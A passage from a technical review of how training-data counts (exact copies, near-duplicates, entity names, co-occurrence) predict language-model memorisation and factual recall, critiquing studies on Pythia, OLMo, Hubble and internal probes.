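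Exact copies still taught the *Hubble* models more than Allen-Zhu and Li's first result would suggest. Given only a name and nationality, the models could choose most of the person's other details correctly from a list. The models may have benefited from the varied biographies of real people on the web. The template may also have helped by repeating the person's first name in every sentence, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that facts are easier to extract when the full name is repeated instead of replaced with pronouns.

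The *Hubble* biographies nevertheless show that a model can recite a passage without being able to recall a fact it states. Each biography ends with a long identification code. The models could reproduce the code when prompted with the rest of the biography, but when prompted with only the name, they continued with a generic statement. When they were prompted with a name and nationality, their accuracy on most other details was also lower the later the detail appeared in the biography.

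### Test questions in a changed form

Varied wordings did not help with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to medicine. *Hubble* inserted paraphrases of MMLU questions into the training data, then tested the models on the original questions. Both models scored at chance, whereas the models trained on exact copies became more accurate as the number of copies increased.

One possible reason is that these models had barely learned to answer such questions. In a general evaluation, *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, compared with 25% for guessing. A paraphrased exam question may help only a model that can already work with the format, whereas a paraphrased biography gives a model another statement of a fact. *Hubble* suggests that a small number of test questions is not enough to teach the task.

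They also inserted questions from WinoGrande, in which the model must decide which of two nouns fits a blank. Some questions appeared as complete sentences with the correct noun filled in, and others in multiple-choice form. When a question had appeared in multiple-choice form but the test used complete sentences, more copies made the models less accurate, and the models did worse than on questions they had never encountered.

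Each WinoGrande question also has a twin, in which a small change in wording makes the other noun correct. The models were less accurate on the twins of inserted questions than on unseen questions, which would happen if they often chose the noun they had memorised from the inserted question. A model that always did so would score 100% on the inserted questions and 0% on their twins.

In *Hubble*, training on some questions from a benchmark hardly improved performance on the rest. Models trained with insertions made small gains on unseen PopQA questions and in some versions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but did slightly worse on unseen WinoGrande questions than models trained without insertions. The number of copies therefore helps predict performance on a test question only if the copies and the test have the same form.

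### One entity under several names

The wording of a question also matters when only the subject's name changes. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about 14,672 facts, using at least two names for each subject. They used the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, such as "Pelé", which they call the canonical name, and titles that redirect to it, such as "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The fact and the accepted answers stayed the same.

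In a pilot experiment on PopQA, changing the name used in a question changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of 14,489 question pairs. Errors after a name change were more common among facts the model seemed to know. It answered correctly with the canonical name in 7,106 pairs, and in 40% of those it was wrong with the other name. In the main experiment, 13 models were most consistent across spelling variants and least consistent across alternative names and abbreviations.

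Nishida and colleagues counted mentions of an entity in two ways. Entity frequency is the number of times the entity appears in the training data under any name. Surface frequency is the number of times it appears under the exact name used in the question. A newspaper mentioned 700 times by its full title and 300 times by its initials has an entity frequency of 1,000, and its surface frequency is 300 if the question uses the initials.

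The table gives the correlation between the logarithm of each count and accuracy on individual questions. The counts for OLMo 2 come from a random 10% of its corpus.

| Model | Canonical name: entity frequency | Canonical name: surface frequency | Other names: entity frequency | Other names: surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.126 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.146 |
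| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.220 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.115 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.217 | 0.138 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.145 | 0.173 |

For canonical names, entity frequency was a better predictor than surface frequency in all ten open models that Nishida and colleagues compared this way. For other names, the results varied, and surface frequency was slightly better for the two largest OLMo 2 models. The correlations are modest, partly because neither count measures whether the answer appears nearby.

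Because common entities tend to have common names, the researchers also calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one count predicts accuracy after controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B and canonical names, the partial correlation was 0.148 for entity frequency and −0.009 for surface frequency, so the frequency of the name added almost nothing to the prediction once entity frequency was known. For other names, both counts helped predict accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.146 for entity frequency and 0.064 for surface frequency.

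The partial correlations suggest that text using one name for a person helps models answer questions that use another, which Nishida and colleagues call cross-surface coupling. Suppose two people each have 100 mentions by canonical name, and one has another 900 by a nickname. The correlations suggest that models answer questions using the canonical names better for the person with the nickname. If models kept knowledge about each name separately, they should do equally well on both people.

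This would explain why entity frequency works better than the surface count for canonical names, since the surface count leaves out useful text that uses other names. However, the evidence is only correlational. Entity frequency may simply be a better measure of how much the corpus discusses a person, because an article may give someone's full name once and then use the surname. For an unusual name, the model must also learn whom the name refers to, and the frequency of that name directly measures how many chances the model has to do so.

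### How much does an altered copy contribute?

A near-duplicate falls between an exact copy and a paraphrase. In *Mosaic Memory*, the source of the planted passages described earlier, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each, including the original, into a book. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and used its loss to score its memorisation of the originals.

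The next table shows how much of the gain from nine extra exact copies remained when the researchers altered those copies. All gains are relative to the 0.59 for a single original.

| Tokens replaced in each extra copy | Score | Gain over one copy | Share of the gain from exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 90% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 29% |

These shares do not convert directly into numbers of copies, because the score cannot exceed 1 and does not rise evenly with repetition. But they show that a copy with 4% of its tokens changed contributes nearly as much as an exact one. The replacements were words that another language model predicted as plausible in context. Random replacements led to weaker memorisation, which suggests that a coherent near-copy contributes more than a garbled one.

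The experiment measured familiarity, not exact reproduction, but near-copies could plausibly help a model reproduce the passage exactly too. If four tokens are replaced at random in each of nine copies, then on average about 9.6 of the ten versions (the original and its nine copies) have the original token at a given position. With 32 replaced, about seven do. The original token therefore remains the most common one at almost every position, although the replaced tokens before it may make it harder for the model to predict.

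Exact counts miss a lot of this exposure in natural text. In the Pile, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of sequences with exact duplicates also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. For 10% of the sequences, near-duplicates were as common as exact ones, so an exact count recorded only about half of the occurrences. A search for shared runs of 50 tokens, the usual threshold for removing duplicates, misses a copy with four replacements spread evenly over 100 tokens.

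The share of copies that exact counts miss varies from none for most repeated sequences to half or more for some, so these counts will usually make the effect of repetition look weaker than it is.

### Which count suits which outcome?

To predict verbatim extraction, researchers should count exact copies and near-duplicates of the passage, giving less weight to versions with more changes. To predict whether a model will correctly answer questions about the fact, they should count documents that state it in any wording and under any of the entity's names. The usual co-occurrence count gives 100 copies of one press release the same weight as 100 independent articles.

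Grouping near-duplicates before counting would show how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 documents state a fact, but 990 are copies of one announcement and the other ten are independent, so there are only 11 distinct texts. At ten points per tenfold increase, the accuracies predicted from the two counts differ by almost 20 points. The true accuracy probably lies between them, since the *Hubble* models did learn facts from exact copies. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one, two and five biographies per person, too few to fit a law relating accuracy to the number of wordings.

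An altered copy of a sentence can also improve verbatim extraction while harming factual recall. One of the invented documents about Lindqvar gives her birth year as 1871, and a near-duplicate gives it as 1872. The near-duplicate helps the model learn to recite almost all of the original sentence, but it also makes the model more likely to answer 1872 when asked when she was born.

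## How well do counts predict a single fact or passage?

Counts predict the average result for a group of facts or passages much better than the result for any one of them. For Pythia-12B, SMI, which combines co-occurrence with specificity and model size, explains 86% of the variance in accuracy between groups of facts. For single facts, the same fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 27 percentage points. Single passages are hard to predict too. Even a model more than half the size of Pythia-12B, trained on the same text in the same order, fails to memorise a fifth of the strings that the larger model memorises.

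### Why averages are easier to predict

Suppose researchers sort questions into four equally large groups by document count, and a model answers 25, 35, 45 and 55% of the questions correctly in the groups, from lowest count to highest. The four averages lie on a straight line, so a fit to them has an R² of 1. The same line has an R² of about 0.05 when it is used to predict single questions, each scored 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.

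- Overall accuracy is 40%, so the variance of the individual scores is 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24.
- The group averages differ from 0.40 by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and the mean of the squared differences is 0.0125.
- A question's group therefore explains 0.0125/0.24, or about 5%, of the variance.

Someone who guessed that the model would fail every question would be right 60% of the time. If they used the groups, they would guess success only for the top group and be right 62.5% of the time.

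Real data look similar. Nishida and colleagues found correlations of 0.10 to 0.24 between entity counts and accuracy on single questions. Squaring these shows that counts explain about 1 to 6% of the variance in accuracy. The correlation of 0.4 between page views and GPT-3's accuracy means that page views explain 16%.

The law describes averages, so a low figure for single questions does not refute it. The variation that counts don't explain is also not just luck at test time. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer each time it gets the same question, so if it fails one question and passes another with the same count, something about the questions or the training must differ.

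### SMI's error on single facts

Jiang and colleagues also published the squared error of their lines on single facts, which corresponds to an error of 27 percentage points. With 400 completions per fact, sampling noise should be at most about 2.5 points, so nearly all of the error must come from real differences between facts with similar SMI.

| Model | Squared error, co-occurrence | Squared error, SMI | Change |
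|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.0686 | 0.0718 | +5% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0688 | 0.0696 | +1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.0744 | 0.0702 | −6% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.0874 | 0.0750 | −14% |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.0733 | 0.0603 | −18% |

For Pythia-12B, replacing co-occurrence with SMI reduces the unexplained variance between groups by almost two thirds, but reduces the squared error on single facts by only a seventh. For the five smallest models, which have up to 160 million parameters, SMI has a higher R² than co-occurrence but a larger error on single facts. Jiang and colleagues write that specificity improves on co-occurrence across all models, which is true of R² but not of the error on single facts.

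For Pythia-14M, both lines seem to give worse predictions than using the overall average for every fact. The model reached 20% accuracy on only 605 of the 12,671 facts, so the variance of its accuracies, which is the squared error from predicting the average, cannot exceed about 0.048. The two lines have squared errors of 0.069 and 0.072. This can happen when a line is fitted to group averages, because a group of ten facts may influence the line as much as a group of a thousand.

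### Four exceptions to the co-occurrence trend

Jiang and colleagues list four facts whose accuracy is far from what their co-occurrence counts would suggest.

| Fact | Paragraphs with the subject | Paragraphs with the object | Paragraphs with both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 398 | 748,860 | 172 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 307 | 967,207 | 160 | 57.0% |
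| Paris is located in Europe | 20,902,571 | 59,408,155 | 3,761,610 | 4.3% |
| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 11,894,303 | 3,718,483 | 1,210,957 | 19.3% |

They present these cases as evidence that specificity matters more than frequency. If so, their formula should rank the sports club Csepel SC and the singer Liis Lemsalu above Paris and Ohio. Whether it does depends on *N*, the total number of paragraphs, which the paper does not give. Writing *n* for the counts in the table, the formula becomes

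I(s,o) = (*n*ₛₒ/*N*) · log₂(*N*/*N*₀), where *N*₀ = *n*ₛ · *n*ₒ/*n*ₛₒ

For Paris and Europe, *N*₀ is 330 million. In a smaller corpus, the two names would co-occur less often than chance predicts, so I(s,o) would be negative and Jiang and colleagues would discard the fact. In a larger corpus, the formula would almost always rank Paris above Csepel SC, because the factor *n*ₛₒ is about 22,000 times as large for Paris. Csepel SC would rank higher only if *N* exceeded 330 million by less than about 80,000.

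The next table gives MI, the rescaled logarithm of I(s,o), for three possible values of *N*, using the scale from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Fact | *N* = 200 million | *N* = 1 billion | *N* = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC, Budapest | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Liis Lemsalu, Estonia | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Paris, Europe | Discarded | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ohio, Columbus | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

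Adjusting for model size does not change the order, so SMI, like the co-occurrence count, predicts higher accuracy for Paris and Ohio. It therefore fails to explain the exceptions that Jiang and colleagues chose to illustrate SMI.

A simpler measure, the share of paragraphs mentioning the subject that also mention the answer, does separate the two pairs. Budapest appears in 43% of the paragraphs that mention Csepel SC, and Estonia in 52% of those that mention Lemsalu, although the paper says "almost always". Europe appears in only 18% of the paragraphs that mention Paris, and Columbus in 10% of those that mention Ohio. These four facts were selected for being unusual, so they can't show that this measure works better in general, but it would be easy to test on the remaining facts.

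### Ignorance or a strict scoring rule?

The 4.3% for Paris is weak evidence about whether the model knows which continent Paris is in. Jiang and colleagues note that the model is more likely to continue "Paris is located in" with "France". That answer is true, but the scoring rule accepts only text that contains "Europe". The paper's wordings for locations include "The country in which [S] is located is" and "The region that holds [S] is", and none of them mentions a continent. The score therefore measures how often the model produces "Europe" rather than another true answer, such as "France".

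Ohio's score may have a different flaw. All 20 published wordings for capitals treat the subject as the capital, as in "[S] is the capital of", and none matches the question shown for Ohio. If the researchers inserted Ohio into those wordings, the model had to complete "Ohio is the capital of" with "Columbus", and 19.3% would be surprisingly high.

Clues in the names may partly explain the two high scores. Csepel is a district of Budapest, so the model could have learned the connection from text that never mentions the club. Liis Lemsalu's name looks Estonian, so a model could guess her citizenship from it. A count of paragraphs about the fact does not reflect either clue.

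So at least some of SMI's error on single facts comes from the test rather than from the model's memory. The amount is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to find which of the 12,671 questions have other true answers and score those answers as correct.

### Which strings will a larger model memorise?

A developer worried about one person's medical record needs to know which passages a model will reproduce, but the extraction laws predict only how many. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which ones by using models that take less compute to train. They took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence and counted them as memorised if the model, given the first 32, reproduced the next 32. They used the Pythia models because all of them were trained on the same data in the same order.

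They used the strings that each smaller model had memorised to predict which strings Pythia-12B would memorise. Precision is the share of the predicted strings that Pythia-12B did memorise, and recall is the share of its memorised strings that were predicted. They also made predictions from Pythia-12B's own checkpoints. The compute figures below are calculated from the number of parameters and training tokens.

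| Forecast from | Share of Pythia-12B's training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Pythia-1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Pythia-12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-12B checkpoint | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
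| Pythia-12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The precision is impressive because Pythia-12B memorised only 1.62% of its sequences, and picking strings at random would give a precision of 0.016. If a small model can recite a string, a larger model trained on the same data almost certainly will too.

It is much less safe to infer that a larger model will not memorise a string because a smaller one did not. Pythia-12B memorised about 2.4 million strings, and Pythia-6.9B missed roughly half a million of them. For a developer who wants to keep certain strings out of a model, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it can mean training a large model that leaks private text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap run. Biderman and colleagues conclude that much smaller models are not a viable way to predict what a large model will memorise.

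Their other results suggest that the exact test has little effect on recall here. When they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, Pythia-6.9B's recall fell only slightly, to 0.775. Recall was 0.807 among Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus.

The checkpoint comparison covers the first 23 million sequences, which all the checkpoints had processed. Only half of the finished model's extractable strings from this set were already extractable from the earliest checkpoint. The other half became extractable later, through further copies of the strings or changes in the model. About 8% of the strings extractable from the earliest checkpoint were no longer extractable from the finished model.

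In this study, only late checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models do. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the result without limiting it to late checkpoints. An early draft of the 2023 paper overstated the checkpoints' recall because of an error in the analysis code. In the corrected figures, the smaller models have higher recall for similar compute.

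### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Biderman and colleagues did not consider the strings' content or number of copies. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, took the memorised strings from the deduplicated Pythia models and sorted them into three categories:

- Recitation covers strings whose last 32 tokens occur at least six times in the training data, such as licences, Bible verses and website boilerplate.
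- Reconstruction covers less common strings that follow a simple pattern, either repeating a phrase or counting upwards, as in "28-63, 28-64, 28-65".
- Recollection covers everything else, that is, strings with at most five copies and no such pattern.

| Category | Strings memorised by Pythia-70M | Strings memorised by Pythia-12B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
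| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Recitation, the category for strings with at least six copies in the training data, accounts for 84% of what Pythia-12B memorised. A rule that flagged every such string would therefore have a recall of 0.84, higher than the forecast from Pythia-6.9B, and would take far less compute. Its precision would probably be much lower, because many strings with that many copies are not memorised. The rule would miss the other 16% of memorised strings. Most of these are recollection, the category that grows fastest with model size.

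Prashanth and colleagues also report that reconstruction rose suddenly near the end of Pythia-12B's training, from 3.0 to 4.1% of memorised strings. This rise appears to be an error in the percentages, because their counts give 2.9% for the finished model.

### Predicting memorisation from many features

Prashanth and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model memorises a given string, using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of features. They used these features:

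- the number of exact copies in the corpus
- the number of strings with a similar meaning, and how many of those also have similar wording
- how common the string's tokens are
- whether the string repeats or counts upwards
- how far standard compression can shorten it
- the model's perplexity on the prompt, the continuation and the whole string.

They compared a single regression for all strings with three separate regressions, one for each category. They also searched for the best way to split the strings into three groups at the quartiles of any feature. The best split used compressibility and then the number of copies, and it did slightly better than the single regression on most measures. The three categories gave still better accuracy and calibration, but many of the strings flagged as recollection were not memorised. The paper plots these gains without giving numbers, so their size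 is hard to judge.

Another limitation of the regression is that it uses the trained model's perplexity on the continuation, which is close to a measure of the outcome itself and cannot be calculated before training. A model that reproduces all 32 tokens under greedy decoding has ranked each of them first, so it usually gave them high probabilities and hence a low perplexity. The other features depend only on the text and the corpus, so a regression limited to them would be a fairer test of what training history predicts.

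Including perplexity in the regression also makes its weights harder to interpret. Among strings with at most five copies, more copies made memorisation more likely. Above five, the number of copies had hardly any effect, and Prashanth and colleagues infer that further exposure contributes little to memorisation. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, found that extraction kept rising up to about 900 copies. Extra copies lower a string's perplexity, so a regression that already includes perplexity leaves little for the count to explain. Prashanth and colleagues mention rescaling the features but not taking logarithms. If they used raw counts, a few strings with thousands of copies would have flattened the trend further.

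Two other weights may help explain why models memorize some rare strings. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. An unpredictable prompt followed by a predictable continuation made both recitation and recollection more likely, perhaps because an unusual prompt has only one continuation in the corpus and so identifies it.

### Are memorised strings merely easy to predict?

Some strings count as memorised even though a model could complete them without having seen them. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a list of program variables numbered t30, t31, t32 and so on. The model reproduced the list perfectly, but by the paper's upper estimate, 100% of it was predictable from the context alone.

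Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether this explains strings that a model seems to memorise after a single exposure. In a sample of strings from the corpus, 94% of those that Pythia-6.9B memorised occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or roughly 30 times over a run of Pythia's length. They examined the remaining 6% by hand.

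| Type | Share of the rarer memorised strings | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable parts are usually in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Text that differs from other copies in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | Number sequences and repeated phrases |
| Composition | 8% | Common patterns combined in a way that the prompt specifies |

Each type has an explanation other than a single exposure. Either the search for exact matches missed other versions of the text, or the model could already generate the string before seeing it in training. Many of Prashanth and colleagues' recollected strings may have similar explanations. Their examples include a Bible passage with verse numbers and a legal passage about the wishes of a child, each with two to four exact copies. Both passages are likely to appear elsewhere with small differences.

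Prashanth and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that the same text is common but split into tokens differently. They found that strings with many similarly worded matches were no more likely to be recollected, and were sometimes less likely to be. Their search required a close match in meaning and wording, so it might miss a statute quoted inside a different document.

Huang and colleagues also inserted new text into training, which directly tests predictability. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens published after the Pile's cutoff date and made a second version of each with its tokens in random order. Both versions contain the same tokens and can appear equally often, but only the original reads as English.

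After a single exposure in training with 128 sequences per update, Pythia-6.9B could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row from the original passages and 5 from the shuffled ones. Larger batches reduced the effect, and Pythia's own training used 1,024 sequences per update, so these models are very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

With 20 or 40 exposures, the models memorised longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones in all but one comparison. Predictable text is therefore easier to memorise at an equal count. But the models also memorised parts of the shuffled passages, which they could not have guessed from knowledge of English, so guessing predictable text does not account for all memorisation.

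Predictability can also distort the measured effect of repetition, as it did for T5, but comparing passages with similar counts reduces the problem. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compared 1,000 passages of equal length from the Pile within three ranges of duplicate count. It measured each passage's complexity by the geometry of a model's representation of it. The researchers found clear patterns between complexity and memorisation only after separating the results by model size and number of copies.

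### Signs early in training

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) followed individual strings through Pythia's training. It used 32 recited strings, 32 recollected strings, and two comparison groups of 32 strings each that the model had not memorised. Strings in one comparison group had at most five copies, and strings in the other had more. The study excluded code and simple repetition.

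In Pythia-1B, the average loss on recited strings diverged from that of the comparison groups after about 256 updates. The loss on recollected strings diverged after about 1,000, which is less than 1% of the run. Many strings that the model will memorise are therefore recognisable long before it can recite them in full. A test that requires 32 matching tokens cannot detect this gradual progress, which may be one reason why early checkpoints had such low recall in the 2023 study.

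To find out why some strings survive with few copies, Eichin and colleagues calculated how each part of a training update changes the loss on a string. The effect is the product of three quantities:

- the size of the update
- how sensitive the string's loss is to changes in the parameters
- the alignment between the update and the direction that would lower that loss, on a scale from −1 to 1.

For recited strings, updates from other training text had negative alignment, so they tended to undo what the model had learned, and further copies restored it. For recollected strings, the alignment with other text was close to zero, so there was little to restore. This could explain why one string needs many copies and another very few, which the count alone cannot explain. The calculation is approximate because Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's state, and Eichin and colleagues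 simulated one update at each checkpoint instead of replaying the training run.

They then predicted which of the 128 strings the finished model had memorised. The results below are for update 10,000, about 7% of the way through training.

| Features | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Loss and the decomposition | 90.6% | 88.3% |

The gain is eight strings out of 128 for Pythia-1B and 14 for Pythia-6.9B, so both figures are uncertain. The researchers left duplicate counts out of the features because both halves of the sample contained equal numbers of common and rare strings. The experiment therefore shows what the decomposition adds to loss as a predictor, but doesn't show what it adds to counts.

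These accuracies would also mean much less on a whole corpus, because half of the 128 strings were memorised, compared with 1.62% of Pythia-12B's training sequences. If a classifier were right about 90.6% of memorised strings and 90.6% of the others, only about 14% of the strings it flagged in such a corpus would be memorised. Eichin and colleagues describe their classifier as a check on their explanation rather than an alternative to methods that cover the full dataset, for which their features would take too much compute to calculate.

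### What counts leave out

Text predictability is the best measured of the remaining influences because of the shuffled passages. Competing facts are harder to assess. The SMI prediction for Paris is lower because the name appears in many paragraphs without "Europe", but SMI counts a paragraph about Paris and France the same as one about Paris fashion. The model learns a competing answer only from the first kind. Counting how often each plausible answer appears with the subject would measure this competition, but Jiang and colleagues did not do this.

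The order of training also matters, since *Hubble*'s models forgot passages whose copies all came early. Huang and colleagues found that when they inserted the same passages equally often at different stages of training, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches.

Biderman and colleagues, however, relied on an earlier finding that a string's position in Pythia's training data does not affect whether the model memorises it. This finding is compatible with the *Hubble* result if most memorised strings have many copies. Moving one copy of a common licence changes little because the others remain spread throughout training, whereas *Hubble* confined all copies of a text to one part of training.

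Allen-Zhu and Li measured one aspect of data quality in their experiments with junk text, but only for a whole corpus. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Prashanth and colleagues included a measure of source quality when predicting single facts or strings, so its effect at that level remains unclear.

Chance may limit how accurate any predictor can be. Two training runs with the same data and settings still differ if they start from different random parameters, and Biderman and colleagues (2026) warn that even broad findings can depend on this starting point. The forecasts for Pythia-12B compared one run of each size, so their errors may reflect both model size and chance. Training the same model twice from different starting points would help separate the two. If the runs agreed on only 90% of the memorised strings, no forecast based on counts and model size could be expected to do better.

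The test itself adds some noise. Eichin and colleagues used the same Pythia models as the 2023 study but could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the strings it had listed as memorised. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers are the cause. Such differences would be enough, because if each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, about 15% of 32-token strings would contain at least one change.

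## Do measurements inside the model improve on prediction from counts?

Measurements inside a trained model are better than Wikipedia page views at predicting how well it recalls facts, but it is unclear whether they improve on counts from the training data. No known study adds an internal measurement to counts, model size and text predictability and then checks whether prediction error on new facts falls. The closest studies use other baselines, and internal measurements add little to the strongest of those baselines.

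### The nested test

Most internal measurements start from a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. A probe is a small predictor, often a weighted sum, that researchers train on hidden states to estimate, for example, whether the model will answer correctly.

The fair test is to add the internal measurement to a formula that already uses counts, model size and text predictability, and see whether predictions improve. This is a nested test because the larger formula includes everything in the smaller one. The test facts must be about subjects absent from the probe's training set. A hidden state can contain more than 4,000 numbers, so a probe can fit a few thousand training facts partly by chance.

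Text predictability should be measured from the corpus, because the trained model's own perplexity is too close to the outcome. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a suitable score. For each run of *n* tokens in a text, it divides the number of times the run occurs in the corpus by the number of times its first *n* − 1 tokens occur, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If "born in" occurs 1,000 times and "born in Harnsted" occurs ten times, the ratio is 0.01.

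The test is needed because a probe that only tracks frequency will still predict accuracy. Let *c* be the correlation between the logarithm of the count and accuracy, *h* the correlation between the internal measurement and accuracy, and *k* the correlation between the count and the measurement. In a linear fit, adding the measurement to the count raises R² by

(*h* − *kc*)² / (1 − *k*²)

If the measurement is related to accuracy only through frequency, *h* equals *kc* and the gain is zero. The table shows this case and two others, with *c* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.8.

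| *h* | R², measurement alone | R², count alone | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the measurement predicts accuracy exactly as well as the count does, but adding it gains only 0.02.

When counts contain errors, adding a probe can improve prediction even if the probe measures only exposure. Suppose the true number of exposures has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, and the count and the probe each have a correlation of 0.8 with that true number, with independent errors. The count alone gives an R² of 0.16, and the two together give 0.20. Models trained on inserted text, such as those in *Hubble*, would provide a cleaner test because researchers know almost exactly how often each inserted biography appeared.

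The interference that Smith and colleagues use to explain their sigmoid is not an internal measurement, since they fitted the curve to outputs alone.

### Linear maps and co-occurrence

Merullo and colleagues studied how a model gets from a subject to the answer. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer produces a hidden state **s** for the name, and the last layer produces a hidden state **o** from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them is complicated, but for some relations a linear map approximates it well:

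**o** ≈ *W***s** + *b*

To find *W*, the researchers took eight examples of the relation and calculated how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. They averaged the results, scaled the average by a factor chosen for each relation, and calculated *b* from the same examples. If one map works for most musicians and their instruments, the model represents the relation linearly.

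They scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the map leads to the same predicted token as the full model. Causality is the share of cases in which editing the subject's hidden state with the map changes the model's answer to a chosen one, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar". They preferred causality because an undertrained model that gives the same answer to everything can score well on faithfulness.

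They applied the method to 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, including eight OLMo checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object co-occur (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appears. Mean causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These thresholds held early and late in training. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but three models are too few to show that size affects it.

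In OLMo-7B, causality correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.74) than with co-occurrence. Whether causality would pass a nested test depends on how strongly co-occurrence correlates with accuracy. If that correlation were 0.90, causality would add almost nothing. If it were 0.70, causality would raise R² from 0.49 to 0.57. Even then, the result would apply only to average accuracy on each relation, because a causality score for the relation between countries and capitals cannot predict which capitals the model will get wrong.

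Some relations do not fit the pattern. OLMo-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about stars and their constellations, although the pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average and causality, the internal measurement, was 44%. Both figures would have predicted much lower accuracy. For foods and their countries of origin, causality reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%, and the gap closed with further training. Causality may therefore sometimes indicate that accuracy is about to rise, and it would be useful to test whether it predicts this better than the growing count does.

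### From the representation back to the count

Merullo and colleagues also ran a nested comparison, but with frequency as the outcome. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate how often a term appears in the training data. One version used only the language model's outputs (its accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer), and the other also used the scores of the linear maps.

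For relations left out of the fit, the map scores halved the average error in estimated object counts, from 4.2 to 2.1 in natural logarithms. A typical estimate was thus off by a factor of about 8 instead of 67. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count.

The researchers then fitted the forest to one model and tested it on another. This table gives the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the true frequency. The last row shows the result of always guessing the average frequency.

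| Predictor | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Co-occurrence, GPT-J | Co-occurrence, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map scores | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Outputs only | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Average frequency | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The method can therefore roughly estimate counts in a private corpus when the model's weights are public. It works better for object counts than for co-occurrence, the count that best predicts recall. Merullo and colleagues describe the improvement on co-occurrence as marginal. Individual estimates can also be far off. The forest fitted to OLMo and tested on GPT-J estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry, when the true number was 27,094.

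These studies infer information about the training data from measurements inside the model. They give a reason to suspect that a probe's success comes from frequency, but they do not test whether hidden states help predict accuracy once frequency is known.

### Predicting how much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, come closer to that test. They gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by an entity's name, and averaged the hidden states of the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. Their probe, KEEN, uses this average to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly. They used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities left out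 of its training.

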